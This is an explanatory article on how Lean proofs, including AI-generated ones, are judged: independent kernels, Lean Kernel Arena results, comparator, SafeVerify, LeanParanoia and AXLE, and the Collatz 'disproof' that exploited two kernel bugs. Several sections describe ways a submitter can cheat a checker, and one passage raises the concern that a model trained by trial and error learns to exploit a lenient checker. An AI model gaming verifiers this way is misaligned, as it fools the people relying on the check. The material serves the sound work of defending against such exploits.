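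The kernel must also work out the type's recursion rules. For natural numbers, the recursor returns the starting value on zero, and on `succ m` it applies the step to the result for `m`. An export file lists these rules, but a careful kernel derives them from the constructors and compares them with the file. If it accepted a file in which the rule for `succ` returned the starting value, `n + 1` would compute to `n`, and `rfl` would prove that `n + 1 = n`.

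Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* emphasises that kiota, a kernel written in Rust, derives the recursor rules again instead of relying on the file's copy. Kiota also re-derives a flag that allows the recursor for types such as equality to compute without a constructor.

Large numbers need special treatment because the logic defines 1,000 as `succ` applied to zero a thousand times. Kernels store it as an ordinary number and add with fast arithmetic, but they must still treat 1,000 as `succ 999` when a proof requires it. The fast arithmetic is safe only if it gives the same results as Lean's definition of addition, so Lean4Lean, Carneiro's kernel, checks that the basic definitions in the file are the ones it expects.

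A mistake here can make a kernel reject valid proofs and accept invalid ones. A Java kernel called tenet-jvm makes both errors, one on each of two tests about base-2 logarithms.

### Nanoda and Lean4Lean

Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust as a separate implementation of Lean's rules. Besides the list of permitted axioms, he has described two other settings. One, with "unsafe" in its name, accepts every axiom. The other is on by default and, after the check, prints the axioms used, so a nanoda run can include an axiom audit that does not depend on Lean's own command. Comparator can use nanoda as a second kernel.

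Nanoda needs about half as much computing time as the official kernel to check Mathlib. Bailey said this is because it has only one job, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management. He also suspected, with less certainty, that its way of numbering variables helps it reuse earlier results.

Carneiro instead wrote Lean4Lean by translating the official C++ kernel into Lean, so it has the same optimizations and probably some of the same mistakes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* states that it is "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro's paper reports that Lean4Lean checks Mathlib and runs 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel.

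People can use Lean to prove things about a kernel written in Lean, which is an advantage over kernels written in other languages. Carneiro has written out the rules of Lean's type theory in Lean and started to prove that his kernel, Lean4Lean, follows them. His paper presents this as ongoing work, so Lean4Lean is only partly verified. A finished proof would show that the program implements the rules, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Lean cannot prove its own logic consistent without further assumptions, unless the logic is already inconsistent. People would also still have to trust the official kernel, which would normally check the correctness proof, and Lean's unverified compiler, which would turn the verified definitions into the program they run.

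### Degrees of independence

How much a second check adds depends on what the two programs share:

| Second check | What it shares with the official kernel | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| `leanchecker` | The kernel's code | Declarations that never went through the kernel |
| Lean4Lean | The algorithm, translated into another language | Also slips in the C++ code, such as memory errors |
| Nanoda | The rules, and the official kernel's behaviour as a guide to unclear cases | Also mistakes in the algorithm |

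A checker is independent only relative to another program. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda that skips some comparisons between proofs. Sonanoda is separate from the official kernel, but running it after nanoda adds little because it would repeat most of nanoda's mistakes.

Even separately written Lean kernels rely on the official kernel as a reference, because Lean has no complete official specification. In January, nanoda accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Hanson asked whether this mattered, since a type checker treats definitions and theorems almost the same way. Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove something false, but he still thought the kernels should match because there was "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". Bailey added the missing check within half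 an hour.

That case was harmless, but it shows how authors remove differences between kernels. If the official kernel were wrong about an unclear rule, the same process could copy the error into the others.

AI agents can now write kernels too, but it is harder to judge how independent those kernels are. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one that Claude Code wrote entirely in Vow, a new language for AI agents. A model may have seen the source code of existing kernels in training, so its kernel could be closer to a port than a separate implementation, even if nobody intended that.

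### Testing the kernels against each other

Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many kernels on the same export files and compares their answers with the correct ones. He deliberately limited it to export files, so its scores don't cover attacks on the Lean system or changes to the theorem's statement.

The copy of 28 November 2026 has 97 invalid proofs that a kernel should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. Some valid tests are whole libraries, including Mathlib. Most of the others are small, and 141 of them form a tutorial that covers one feature of the type theory at a time, so that someone writing a new kernel can work through them in order.

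A kernel may also decline a test, for example because it doesn't support a feature. The arena counts crashes and timeouts as declined too, and does not treat any of these as errors. It ranks the kernels by these criteria, in this order:

1. the fewest invalid proofs accepted
2. the fewest valid proofs rejected
3. the shortest time to check Mathlib
4. the fewest tests declined

A test of proof checkers has to count both the invalid proofs they accept and the valid proofs they reject. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-reject"* describes a dummy program that rejects everything. In an early copy of the arena, it rejected all 42 invalid proofs, a perfect score for soundness, but accepted none of the 94 valid ones.

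The arena had five checkers in February 2026: the official kernel, Lean4Lean, nanoda, a deliberately simple kernel by Breitner, and rpylean, an unfinished Python kernel. By late November it listed 36 entries, in languages that include COBOL, TeX and x86 assembly. Not all of these are separate implementations. For example, Kefir and kefir-wasm are the same version of one program built in two ways.

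This table shows a selection from the November copy. Its count of declined proofs leaves out the corner cases:

| Kernel | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Valid and invalid proofs declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 s |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| overfull | TeX | 0 | 0 | 67 | Timed out |
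| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 1 | 44 | Timed out |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 0 | 2 | 96 s |

The arena calculates these virtual times by counting the instructions each program executes and assuming 6 billion per second. This makes results comparable across computers but doesn't account for the time saved by running several threads at once. Nanoda uses four threads in the arena, so it would probably take less than 16 minutes on a real machine with enough cores.

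Of the 36 entries, 25 gave no wrong answers, although some of those declined many tests. Two others never accepted an invalid proof but rejected valid ones. The remaining nine each accepted one to six invalid proofs.

Those nine made 29 wrong acceptances. Judging by the test names, 24 involved data types or their recursion rules, which are among the most intricate parts of a kernel. Six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. Two pairs among the six are close relatives, but even counting each pair once, four programs had the same gap. The number of kernels that accept a proof is therefore a poor measure of how well it has been checked. Acceptance by two well-tested kernels with little in common is better evidence than acceptance by a dozen weak ones.

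The ranking can also be misleading. Overfull, the TeX kernel, ranks above Lean4Lean because it made no errors on the tests it attempted, even though Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib and overfull cannot.

Test results change as developers fix their kernels and people add tests. Breitner reported in February that writing the first tests had already helped uncover and fix problems in both nanoda and Lean4Lean. A kernel that passes every test may still have bugs that no test covers, since its developers may have fixed it only for the tested cases.

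### When a kernel rejects a valid proof

One of Lean4Lean's seven wrong rejections is the test `navier-stokes-euler`. It is almost certainly a formal proof that OpenAI published in September 2026, because the test's name matches the repository described in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's theorems state that, for some smooth starting conditions and forces, the solutions do not stay smooth. The repository also contains a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify the work in Lean.

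The official kernel accepts the file in 11.2 minutes, and nanoda accepts it in 8.2. In all, 27 of the 36 entries accept it and eight decline it or run out of time. Only Lean4Lean rejects it, after 76 seconds.

The arena's results don't include a reason for the rejection, but Lean4Lean's other mistakes may help explain it. Five of them are on small speed tests with names such as `unfold-before-literal` and `ite-taken-branch`, which suggest that the result depends on choosing a good order of unfolding. The official kernel takes between 2 and 19 seconds on each of these tests, while Lean4Lean rejects each in under a second. Lean4Lean may be unfolding in an unhelpful order, stopping at an internal limit and reporting the failure as a rejection. An error in the proof is less likely, since Lean4Lean also rejects small examples that the arena's maintainers know to be valid.

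The same pattern casts some doubt on Lean4Lean's perfect record with invalid proofs. Several speed tests have an invalid twin. Lean4Lean rejected `unfold-before-literal` and its twin in 775 milliseconds each, with nearly the same memory use. It may have stopped at the same place both times, before reaching the error in the invalid one.

Practical limits can have the same effect in other kernels. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* mentions that nanoda gives each thread a fixed 16 MiB of memory for nested function calls. Some tests need more, so the arena raises the limit to 256 MiB. The arena also cannot distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so it reports them all as rejections. With its usual limit, nanoda might fail on a valid proof for lack of memory.

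Lean4Lean may also fail on a file from another Lean release, because it checks the basic definitions it expects. In February, it began to fail on some tests after Breitner updated them to include changes that made nanoda accept a proof. For OpenAI's file, a version difference seems a weaker explanation than an internal limit, because Lean4Lean accepts a Mathlib export from Lean 4.36.0 and ran for more than a minute before rejecting OpenAI's file.

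Some disagreements arise because every kernel's procedure for checking equality is incomplete. The arena's corner cases include a group that appears to test whether a kernel that accepts a = b and b = c also accepts a = c. In one such set, the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean all accept the two steps but reject a = c. A proof that relies on such a comparison can fail after a small change in how it is written, even though the theorem is still true.

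A wrong rejection is much less serious than a wrong acceptance, because it cannot make anyone believe a false theorem. Disagreements between kernels still take work to resolve, and a majority vote is not enough. In July's kernel bug, the official kernel wrongly accepted a proof that nanoda correctly rejected. Someone has to find the first declaration on which the kernels disagree, then determine whether the rejecting kernel found a type error or ran out of some resource. If it ran out, the author can often split the proof into smaller lemmas or state the intermediate results explicitly, so that both kernels have less to compute.

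## How is an untrusted proof judged against a trusted statement?

A kernel can confirm that a submitted proof is valid, but whoever asked for the proof also needs to know that it proves their theorem. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, pointed out to other Lean users that a file supposedly filling the gap in someone's theorem may compile without warnings even if its author has slightly changed the theorem or added axioms.

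Suppose you want a number whose square is 2,209. You write a challenge, which is a file containing the trusted statement and gaps for the submitter to fill:

```
def square (n : Nat) : Nat := n * n

def root : Nat := sorry

theorem root_spec : square root = 2209 := sorry
```

The answer is 47, and the proof is one word because Lean can compute 47 × 47:

```
def square (n : Nat) : Nat := n * n

def root : Nat := 47

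theorem root_spec : square root = 2209 := rfl
```

A dishonest submitter could instead define `square` so that it returns 2209 for every input. Then `root` could be 0, and the same one-word proof would pass. `#print axioms` would list no axioms, and both the official kernel and nanoda would accept the theorem, because it is true for that meaning of `square`. You would spot the change in a file this short, but in a long submission it could be in a helper file or a piece of notation, with the theorem's text unchanged.

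The submission can also interfere with the comparison. Building a Lean file runs its metaprograms, and one of them could rewrite your challenge to match the submission.

The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, wrote comparator to deal with both problems. According to its README, the tool was meant to judge proofs by language models in Kaggle competitions, and the team behind the AI Mathematical Olympiad gave feedback.

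### How comparator checks a submission

A short configuration file names the challenge, the submission, the theorems to check, the definitions left open and the permitted axioms. For the example, the theorem is `root_spec`, the open definition is `root`, and the axioms are Lean's standard three. Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the declarations as text with lean4export.
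2. It builds and exports the submission in the same way. The submitter's code runs during this build. It can read the whole file system, but it can write only to `/dev` and to the project's `.lake` folder, where Lean keeps compiled files. During the export, it can write only to `/dev`.
3. It compares the statement of each requested theorem in the two exports, together with the declarations that the statement uses. This catches the false `square`.
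4. It checks that the proofs of the requested theorems use only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the submission's declarations through the official kernel, and through nanoda if the user has turned that on. This catches a theorem that a metaprogram added without a proof.

Step 3 compares terms in Lean's core language. If the submission redefines the `=` sign, the text of `root_spec` stays the same but its term changes, so it no longer matches the trusted one. The comparison also always covers the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, such as those behind its fast arithmetic.

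Comparator exports the challenge before any of the submission's code runs, so that code cannot change the comparison by tampering with the compiled challenge.

This protection fails if you have already built the submission, because its code could have rewritten the challenge during the build. In the discussion that Rute started, Böving confirmed that the README's warning against this is meant to prevent such an attack. Opening the submission in an editor has the same risk, since Lean runs the tactics to display their results. Judging each submission in a fresh copy of the project is probably also wise, because the previous submission could have written to `.lake`.

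### Why comparator doesn't load compiled files

Comparator's developers have a general policy of not loading `.olean` files into its process, because a crafted file can carry invalid data, like the malformed number that lean4checker and SafeVerify failed to detect.

lean4export still has to read the compiled submission, which it does in its own sandbox. If a crafted file took control of the exporter, the attacker could make it write any text. Comparator would then parse that text as data, compare its statements with the challenge and check its proofs in the kernel. The attacker would gain little, because a false theorem would still need a proof that the kernel accepts.

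The official kernel, however, runs inside comparator's process. The developers argue that this is safe because the worst an attacker could do is make the kernel accept a bad proof, and the same trick would work if the kernel ran separately. This argument is convincing if the official kernel is the only checker. But if nanoda also runs, an attack that corrupted the process's memory could in principle change how comparator handles nanoda's answer too, so running the official kernel in a separate process would be safer.

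### What happens when the submitter changes something

The table applies the README's rules to hand-written variants of the example. One row assumes the challenge also contained a helper lemma, `square_one`, which proves `square 1 = 1`.

| Change in the submission | Comparator's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `square` returns 2209 for every input | Rejects | The statement uses `square`, and its definition differs |
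| `root` is 0, and a new axiom states that `square root = 2209` | Rejects | The proof uses an axiom that is not on the list |
| The main theorem is called `root_correct` | Rejects | The submission has no theorem called `root_spec` |
| The helper lemma is called `square_of_one` | Accepts | The statement of `root_spec` does not use the lemma |
| `root` is an integer instead of a natural number | Rejects | An open definition must keep its type |
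| `root` is `40 + 7` | Accepts | An open definition can have any body of the right type |

An axiom audit would also find the axiom in the second row. The changed `square` is more dangerous because neither an axiom audit nor any kernel would flag it, since it has the form of a normal definition.

### Definitions that the submitter fills in

The last row of the table points to a limit of the method. For an open definition, comparator checks the name, type, some technical settings, axioms and whether the kernel accepts it, but not whether the definition is a useful answer. A submitter could define `root` as the result of a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is 2,209. The theorem would be true, but you would not have learned the number.

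*Comparator* gives a more serious example, in which a challenge leaves open a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and asks for a proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The submitter is meant to fill in "true" or "false" and so settle the conjecture. A submitter can instead define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself.

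The developers therefore say that these definitions always need a separate check, possibly by a person. In simple cases a mechanical rule can do this, for example by requiring `root` to be a plain numeral or `ChallengeSolution` to be exactly `True` or `False`. I know of no rule that works for mathematical constructions in general, so a person has to read those.

*Lean Eval*, a benchmark that Lean's developers score with comparator, lets one problem leave several definitions, instances (declarations that tell Lean, for example, how to add elements of a type) and theorems open for the submitter to fill in. Problem authors must name every instance, because comparator finds open declarations by name and Lean's automatically generated names can change. The check on the submitted definitions is only as strict as the theorems that constrain them.

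### What the user still has to trust

The guarantee holds only if you control or trust the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings.

You also have to trust any compiled library that you download. *Comparator* permits downloading a cache of Mathlib before the check if you trust that nobody has altered it. If a definition in the cache had been changed, the challenge and the submission would both use the changed definition, so their statements would match. The kernel would not reject the definition, because it would be valid, and you would receive a correct proof of a different theorem. You can avoid relying on the cache by building the library from source before the submission is on the computer.

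The library's version matters for the same reason. Lean Eval supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Its automatic tests check that the problems compile with both, but not that each statement means the same thing in both. The benchmark therefore records the Lean version and the exact version of the problem set for each result.

The standalone comparator uses landrun as its sandbox, a Linux program that restricts which files another program can use. The July 2026 version of the README recommends running comparator through a second tool, `systemd-run`, to guard against a landrun vulnerability that Linux 7.1 was due to fix. The `systemd-run` command includes a setting that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Presumably, the submission's code could otherwise contact a program outside the sandbox and get it to do something forbidden.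 Comparator must also run from an account without administrator rights.

According to *Lean Eval*, the newer Lean 4.35.0 and 4.36.0-rc2 toolchains include comparator, the exporter, the Lean checker and nanoda, so their versions always match. These toolchains use bubblewrap as the Linux sandbox instead of landrun, and the settings that pointed to landrun no longer have any effect. Users of these versions do not need the old command, but they still have to trust bubblewrap and the Linux features it relies on. *Lean Eval* also instructs users to install bubblewrap and Lean outside any folder a submission can write to, so that one submission cannot replace the tools used to judge the next.

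You can avoid relying on comparator's sandbox by building the submission elsewhere, for example on a disposable virtual machine, and copying the compiled folder over. Comparator does not rebuild a submission that is already fully built, so the submitter's code never runs on the machine that does the checking.

You have to trust at least one kernel. With nanoda enabled, a false proof has to get past both kernels, and that alone would have stopped one that relied on Kumar's July 2026 kernel bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) identifies two kernel bugs, fixed in that release, that affected people who used comparator without a second kernel. Nanoda is optional in the standalone tool, but Lean Eval always requires it. Anyone judging untrusted proofs should probably require it too.

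Comparator is also fairly new. In October 2025, leanprover's *Comparator* (2025) warned that nobody had independently tested the program against malicious input. The later README omits this warning.

### SafeVerify

SafeVerify compares two compiled files, a target with gaps and a submission. According to its README, it replays both files through the official kernel, then checks that every declaration in the target has a match in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same body unless the target's version depends on `sorry`. By default, SafeVerify permits only the three standard axioms.

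SafeVerify compares more of the file than comparator does. If the target contained `square_one` and the submitter renamed it, SafeVerify would report the declaration as missing, although the change doesn't affect `root_spec`. SafeVerify also checks the axioms of every definition and theorem in the submission, so an abandoned draft lemma with a custom axiom could make it reject a good proof.

SafeVerify is more lenient about definitions that depend on a gap. Suppose the challenge defined `area` as `square root` (the function `square` applied to `root`) and asked for a proof that `area = 2209`. If `root` contains a `sorry`, `area` depends on it too, and SafeVerify would let the submitter rewrite both, so a submission that set `root` to 0 and `area` to 2209 would pass. SafeVerify's README says that such definitions can change and suggests restructuring the problem. Comparator should reject this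 submission, because the challenge's author lists the open definitions by name and would list only `root`.

SafeVerify does not sandbox the build, so the user must sandbox it separately. It also replays only the submission's own file, which is the gap Carneiro pointed out. It cannot easily detect replaced code, such as definitions marked `@[extern]` or `@[implemented_by]`. This rarely matters for a mathematical proof without native evaluation, but it matters for a verified program that people want to run.

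### LeanParanoia

LeanParanoia checks a named theorem for signs of cheating, without comparing it to a trusted statement. Its README, *LeanParanoia*, lists checks for `sorry`, unusual axioms, forged constructors and recursors, native evaluation and replaced code, including the `@[csimp]` replacements that hid Wieser's false axiom. The tool also runs lean4checker and searches the source for patterns such as `local notation`, which can change what a statement means.

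In the README's example, the tool reports three failures for a theorem that uses `native_decide`: extra axioms, a call to compiled code and a replay error. This overlap is useful because an attacker would have to get past all the checks at once.

However, LeanParanoia would presumably accept the submission with the false `square`, because it contains nothing suspicious and the tool has no original definition to compare it with. The README warns that the tool is new, cannot guarantee soundness and should not be the only check on an important proof, for which it recommends comparator or SafeVerify. LeanParanoia makes the most sense for a library that a model wrote from scratch, where no trusted statement exists yet and a person will read the theorems anyway.

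### AXLE

AXLE is a free cloud service from Axiom Math, a company that builds AI provers. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* describes how AXLE judges proofs. Like SafeVerify, AXLE compares the submission with every declaration in a trusted file and rejects `sorry`, unexpected axioms and `unsafe` definitions. It runs each request in its own sandboxed process without network access. By default, it replaces the submission's imports with a standard set, so the submission cannot import an altered library.

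By default, AXLE accepts a submitted statement if it matches the trusted one after the kernel simplifies them. If a submitter wrote `square root = 2200 + 9`, AXLE should accept it, but comparator and SafeVerify would not, because they compare statements without simplifying them. AXLE's rule is safe because statements that the kernel treats as equal have the same meaning.

AXLE can also check whether a submission disproves the challenge. Originally, if the challenge asked for `root`, the submitter only had to show that `square root` was not 2209 for their own definition of `root`, so choosing 0 would apparently have been enough. According to Axiom Math's *Changelog* (2026), a disproof must now cover every possible value of `root`. Axiom Math made this change in version 1.6.0 on 29 July, two weeks after introducing the option.

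AXLE's main omission, which is deliberate, is that it does not replay the proof. It assumes that Lean's kernel has already checked every declaration in the environment, so a metaprogram that adds an unchecked theorem, like Limperg's `falso`, can get past it. Axiom Math does not expect to change this and refers people with untrusted code to stricter tools.

| Tool | What it compares with the trusted statement | How it re-checks the proof | What it omits |
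|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The requested theorems and the definitions in their statements | Official kernel, and nanoda if enabled | Whether a filled-in definition is a useful answer |
| SafeVerify | Every declaration in the trusted file | Official kernel, without the imports | Sandboxing and replaced code |
| LeanParanoia | Nothing | Official kernel, through lean4checker | Whether the theorem is the one you wanted |
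| AXLE | Every declaration in the trusted file | It does not | Declarations that skipped the kernel |

### Does the missing replay matter in practice?

AXLE skips the replay to save time. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Axiom Math, ran AXLE, SafeVerify and comparator on the same 1,000 requests, drawn at random from AXLE's real traffic. They allowed each check up to ten minutes. The median time was about 1 second for AXLE, 10 seconds for SafeVerify and 96 seconds for comparator.

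Comparator ran out of time on 62 requests and agreed with AXLE on the other 938. SafeVerify returned a verdict on 999 and disagreed with AXLE on seven. In all seven, the challenge contained private helper declarations. Lean includes the file's name in the stored name of a private declaration, so the same helper had different names in the two files, and SafeVerify reported it as missing. The proofs were valid, and comparator accepted them.

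AXLE's perfect agreement with comparator is weaker evidence than it looks. Both tools rejected 880 submissions and accepted only 58, and a proof that AXLE wrongly accepted could only be among those 58. If one in 20 of AXLE's acceptances were wrong, a sample of 58 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. There are probably no wrong acceptances among the submissions on which comparator timed out, though. The comparison with SafeVerify shows that AXLE accepted at most 59 submissions in total, so it rejected at least 61 of the 62 that timed out.

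The sample also came from users with little reason to attack the service. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that people can write proofs designed to pass AXLE and fail the other tools, and they describe AXLE as a tool for cooperative users. But one of its main uses is training models by trial and error, and they share Rute's concern that a model may learn to exploit a lenient checker. The missing replay is one gap a model could find.

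A practical compromise is to use AXLE for every attempt and comparator only for those that AXLE accepts. In this test, comparator averaged about 150 seconds of processing per request, so checking the 58 accepted proofs would take about 8,700 seconds. AXLE needed about 9,200 seconds for all 1,000 requests. The extra check would therefore roughly double the computing time, whereas running comparator on everything would increase it about sixteenfold. As a model improved, AXLE would accept a larger share of its proofs and the extra check would take longer, but during training comparator could then check a random sample of the accepted proofs instead.

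## Can every kernel be wrong at once?

A false proof that fools one kernel will usually fail in another that different people wrote, so running both is safer. Much now depends on this argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody will read. The Hindustan Times wrote in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that Lean's kernel exists in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

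Some invented numbers show why the argument for using several kernels sounds convincing. Suppose a kernel wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 false proofs. If a second kernel has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, both accept a given false proof with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A third such kernel lowers this to one in a billion. If n kernels have independent errors and each has error rate p, they all accept the false proof with probability pⁿ.

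Multiplying each kernel's probability of accepting a false proof is correct only if the errors are independent. For any two kernels, the probability that both accept a false proof is the probability that the first accepts it times the probability that the second accepts it given that the first did. If both kernels have the same fault, the second probability can be close to 1.

Suppose a tenth of each kernel's errors come from a fault that all the kernels have, such as the same misreading of an unclear rule, and the rest are independent. The chance that every kernel accepts a false proof is then much higher:

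| Number of kernels | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The shared fault alone lets through one false proof in 10,000, and adding kernels can't reduce that. A second kernel still makes a false proof about ten times less likely to pass, but a third makes almost no further difference to that likelihood.

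### When someone is searching

The calculation also assumes that false proofs arrive at random. A model trained by trial and error may make millions of attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false proof that both kernels accept, the chance of at least one such proof in a million attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Training then rewards whatever succeeded, so later attempts are more likely to use the same trick.

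The error rate on typical false proofs hardly matters against a deliberate attacker, who needs to find only one usable fault in each kernel. If the attacker has an independent 30% chance of finding one in each, the chance of success is 9% against two kernels and 2.7% against three. Although 9% is far higher than one in a million, a second kernel is still well worth having on these numbers.

An attacker who has found a fault in each kernel must still combine them, because each kernel must accept every declaration in the file. If one lemma exploits a fault in the official kernel and the next exploits a fault in nanoda, nanoda will reject the first and the official kernel will reject the second. Both kernels have to accept the same false step, though they can do so for different reasons. Until July 2026 it was reasonable to hope that this would be too hard in practice.

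### Bug hunts with AI models

In March 2026, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False` in several checkers. He found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

These numbers don't show that Rocq is the weakest of the four, because Stérin gave the model more expert hints for Rocq than for the others, and a search with better hints should find more bugs. Rocq's kernel also has a lot of code in which to look for bugs. In *response to Lasse Rempe-Gillen*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Wiedijk (2014) called it a large piece of code by very clever people. He thought that only the HOL family of provers, which includes HOL Light, really had small kernels.

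Both of Lean's alternative kernels had faults, but no false proof from this search got past the official kernel, so none could have fooled all three. Four months later, in July, Patrick Hulin found a fault in the official kernel too (issue #14484), with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The kernel checked that definitions and theorems contained no free variables, which are placeholders that nothing in the declaration defines. According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference, it did not check this for opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from the logic. The repair added that check. The bug would not have helped anyone get a false proof past comparator, but it showed that the value of a search that finds nothing depends on the model and the person doing the searching.

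Better models also weaken the assumption of independence, because a model that is good at finding faults in one kernel is probably good at finding them in another. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to have a weak model, with a 10% chance of finding a fault in each kernel, or a strong one, with a 50% chance. The average is 30% per kernel, but the chance of finding a fault in both is 13%, rather than the 9% that independence would give.

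### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a certain procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. If the number is even, the procedure halves it, and if it is odd, the procedure multiplies it by three and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and nanoda accepted it. Lawrence Paulson opened *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, by announcing the refutation as sensational news, then told readers that the proof was wrong.

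On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue #14576. The reduction showed that the problem had nothing to do with number theory. Any statement can be proved from `False`, including the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

De Moura then published a postmortem. The Tildes user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reposted much of it. It traces the fault to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are data types that appear inside other data types in their own definitions. A simple example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

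```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

`List` has a parameter, which is the type of the list's elements, and here that parameter is the very type that the declaration is defining. The kernel first rewrites such a declaration into a simpler form. A comment in its source code, which a Lean user quoted on Lean's Zulip chat forum, describes the method. The kernel makes a special copy of the outer type with the new type built in, and declares the two together:

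```
Tree.node     : TreeList → Tree
TreeList.nil  : TreeList
TreeList.cons : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
```

The kernel then checks these declarations by its ordinary rules. This check could miss an error if the outer type had a parameter that its constructors didn't use, which programmers call a phantom parameter. For example, a type `TaggedList` might take a number as a label as well as the type of its elements. The label appears nowhere in the constructors, so it disappears from the kernel's copy. The kernel checked only the copy, so it never checked that the label in the original declaration was a number. Someone could put an expression there that broke the typing rules and use the resulting type to prove `False`.

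Nanoda did check that expression, so the official kernel's bug alone would not have made it accept a false proof. However, the version Kumar used was a week old and had a different bug, which involved projections. A projection is an expression that takes one part out of a larger object, such as the second half of a pair. It records the name of the type it is taking apart, and nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the projection bug, and a fixed version of nanoda came out about a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug.

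Kumar's proof put a bad projection in the place that the official kernel skipped. Both kernels accepted it, because nanoda processed the projection but did not check the name.

The official kernel's bug was particularly easy to combine with others because the kernel didn't check an expression at all, so an attacker could use whatever expression fooled the other kernel. If the official kernel had checked it badly instead, the attacker would have needed an expression that both kernels accepted.

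### Why comparator and Lean4Lean missed it

Comparator's sandbox and text export stop a submission from interfering with the checker or sending it corrupted data, but Kumar's proof needed to do neither. It needed a metaprogram to send the declaration directly to the kernel, because the elaborator would have caught the bad expression. The declaration was then ordinary data that survived the export, and the official kernel made the same mistake when comparator gave it the text version. An axiom audit would not have caught the proof of `False` either, because the proof used no axioms.

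Comparator would have rejected the proof if the user had enabled an up-to-date nanoda. Lean4Lean would not have rejected it, because Carneiro had translated its code for data types from the official kernel, and the translation omitted the same check. De Moura described the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory, but even a careful translation can copy such a bug.

Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and the new release came out the same day. The kernel now also checks the arguments given for phantom parameters.

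Arthur Adjedj then pointed out a related case that the repair didn't cover. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* concerns a type that refers to itself with a different parameter from the one in its declaration. Nobody had found a way to derive `False` from this case, so the arena let kernels either accept or reject it. Lean 4.34.0 later made the kernel reject such declarations.

The arena also turned Gopinathan's example into a test. In a copy of Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* from 25 August, 15 of the 19 entries rejected the false proof, including Lean4Lean, which had evidently been fixed by then. One declined and one crashed. The two that accepted it were `parse-only`, which, judging by its name, only reads the file, and the official kernel from Lean 4.28.0. Projects often stay on an old version of Lean so that their proofs keep working. If they also use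 that version's kernel to check new proofs from strangers, they remain exposed to every bug that later versions fixed.

Kumar believed the two bugs came to light within a week of each other by coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had just become available. If he was right, attackers and defenders will often find faults in several kernels at about the same time. If the model did use the report, then publishing a repair for one kernel gives attackers half of a combined exploit, which works until users update. A judge of untrusted proofs should therefore update both kernels as soon as a repair comes out for either.

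### The bugs that followed

Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one in the Collatz proof, and another fixes a possible one. The rest make the kernel stricter or more robust without fixing a known soundness bug. Several change the code for nested types. For example, the kernel now rejects names containing `_nested`, because they could clash with the names it generates for its own copies.

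Apart from the Collatz bug, one fix in that release mattered to comparator users who relied on the official kernel alone. It concerned types whose level the kernel must simplify to determine whether they are propositions. Lean restricts what a program may extract from a proof, and the kernel may not apply these restrictions if it fails to detect that a type might be a proposition.

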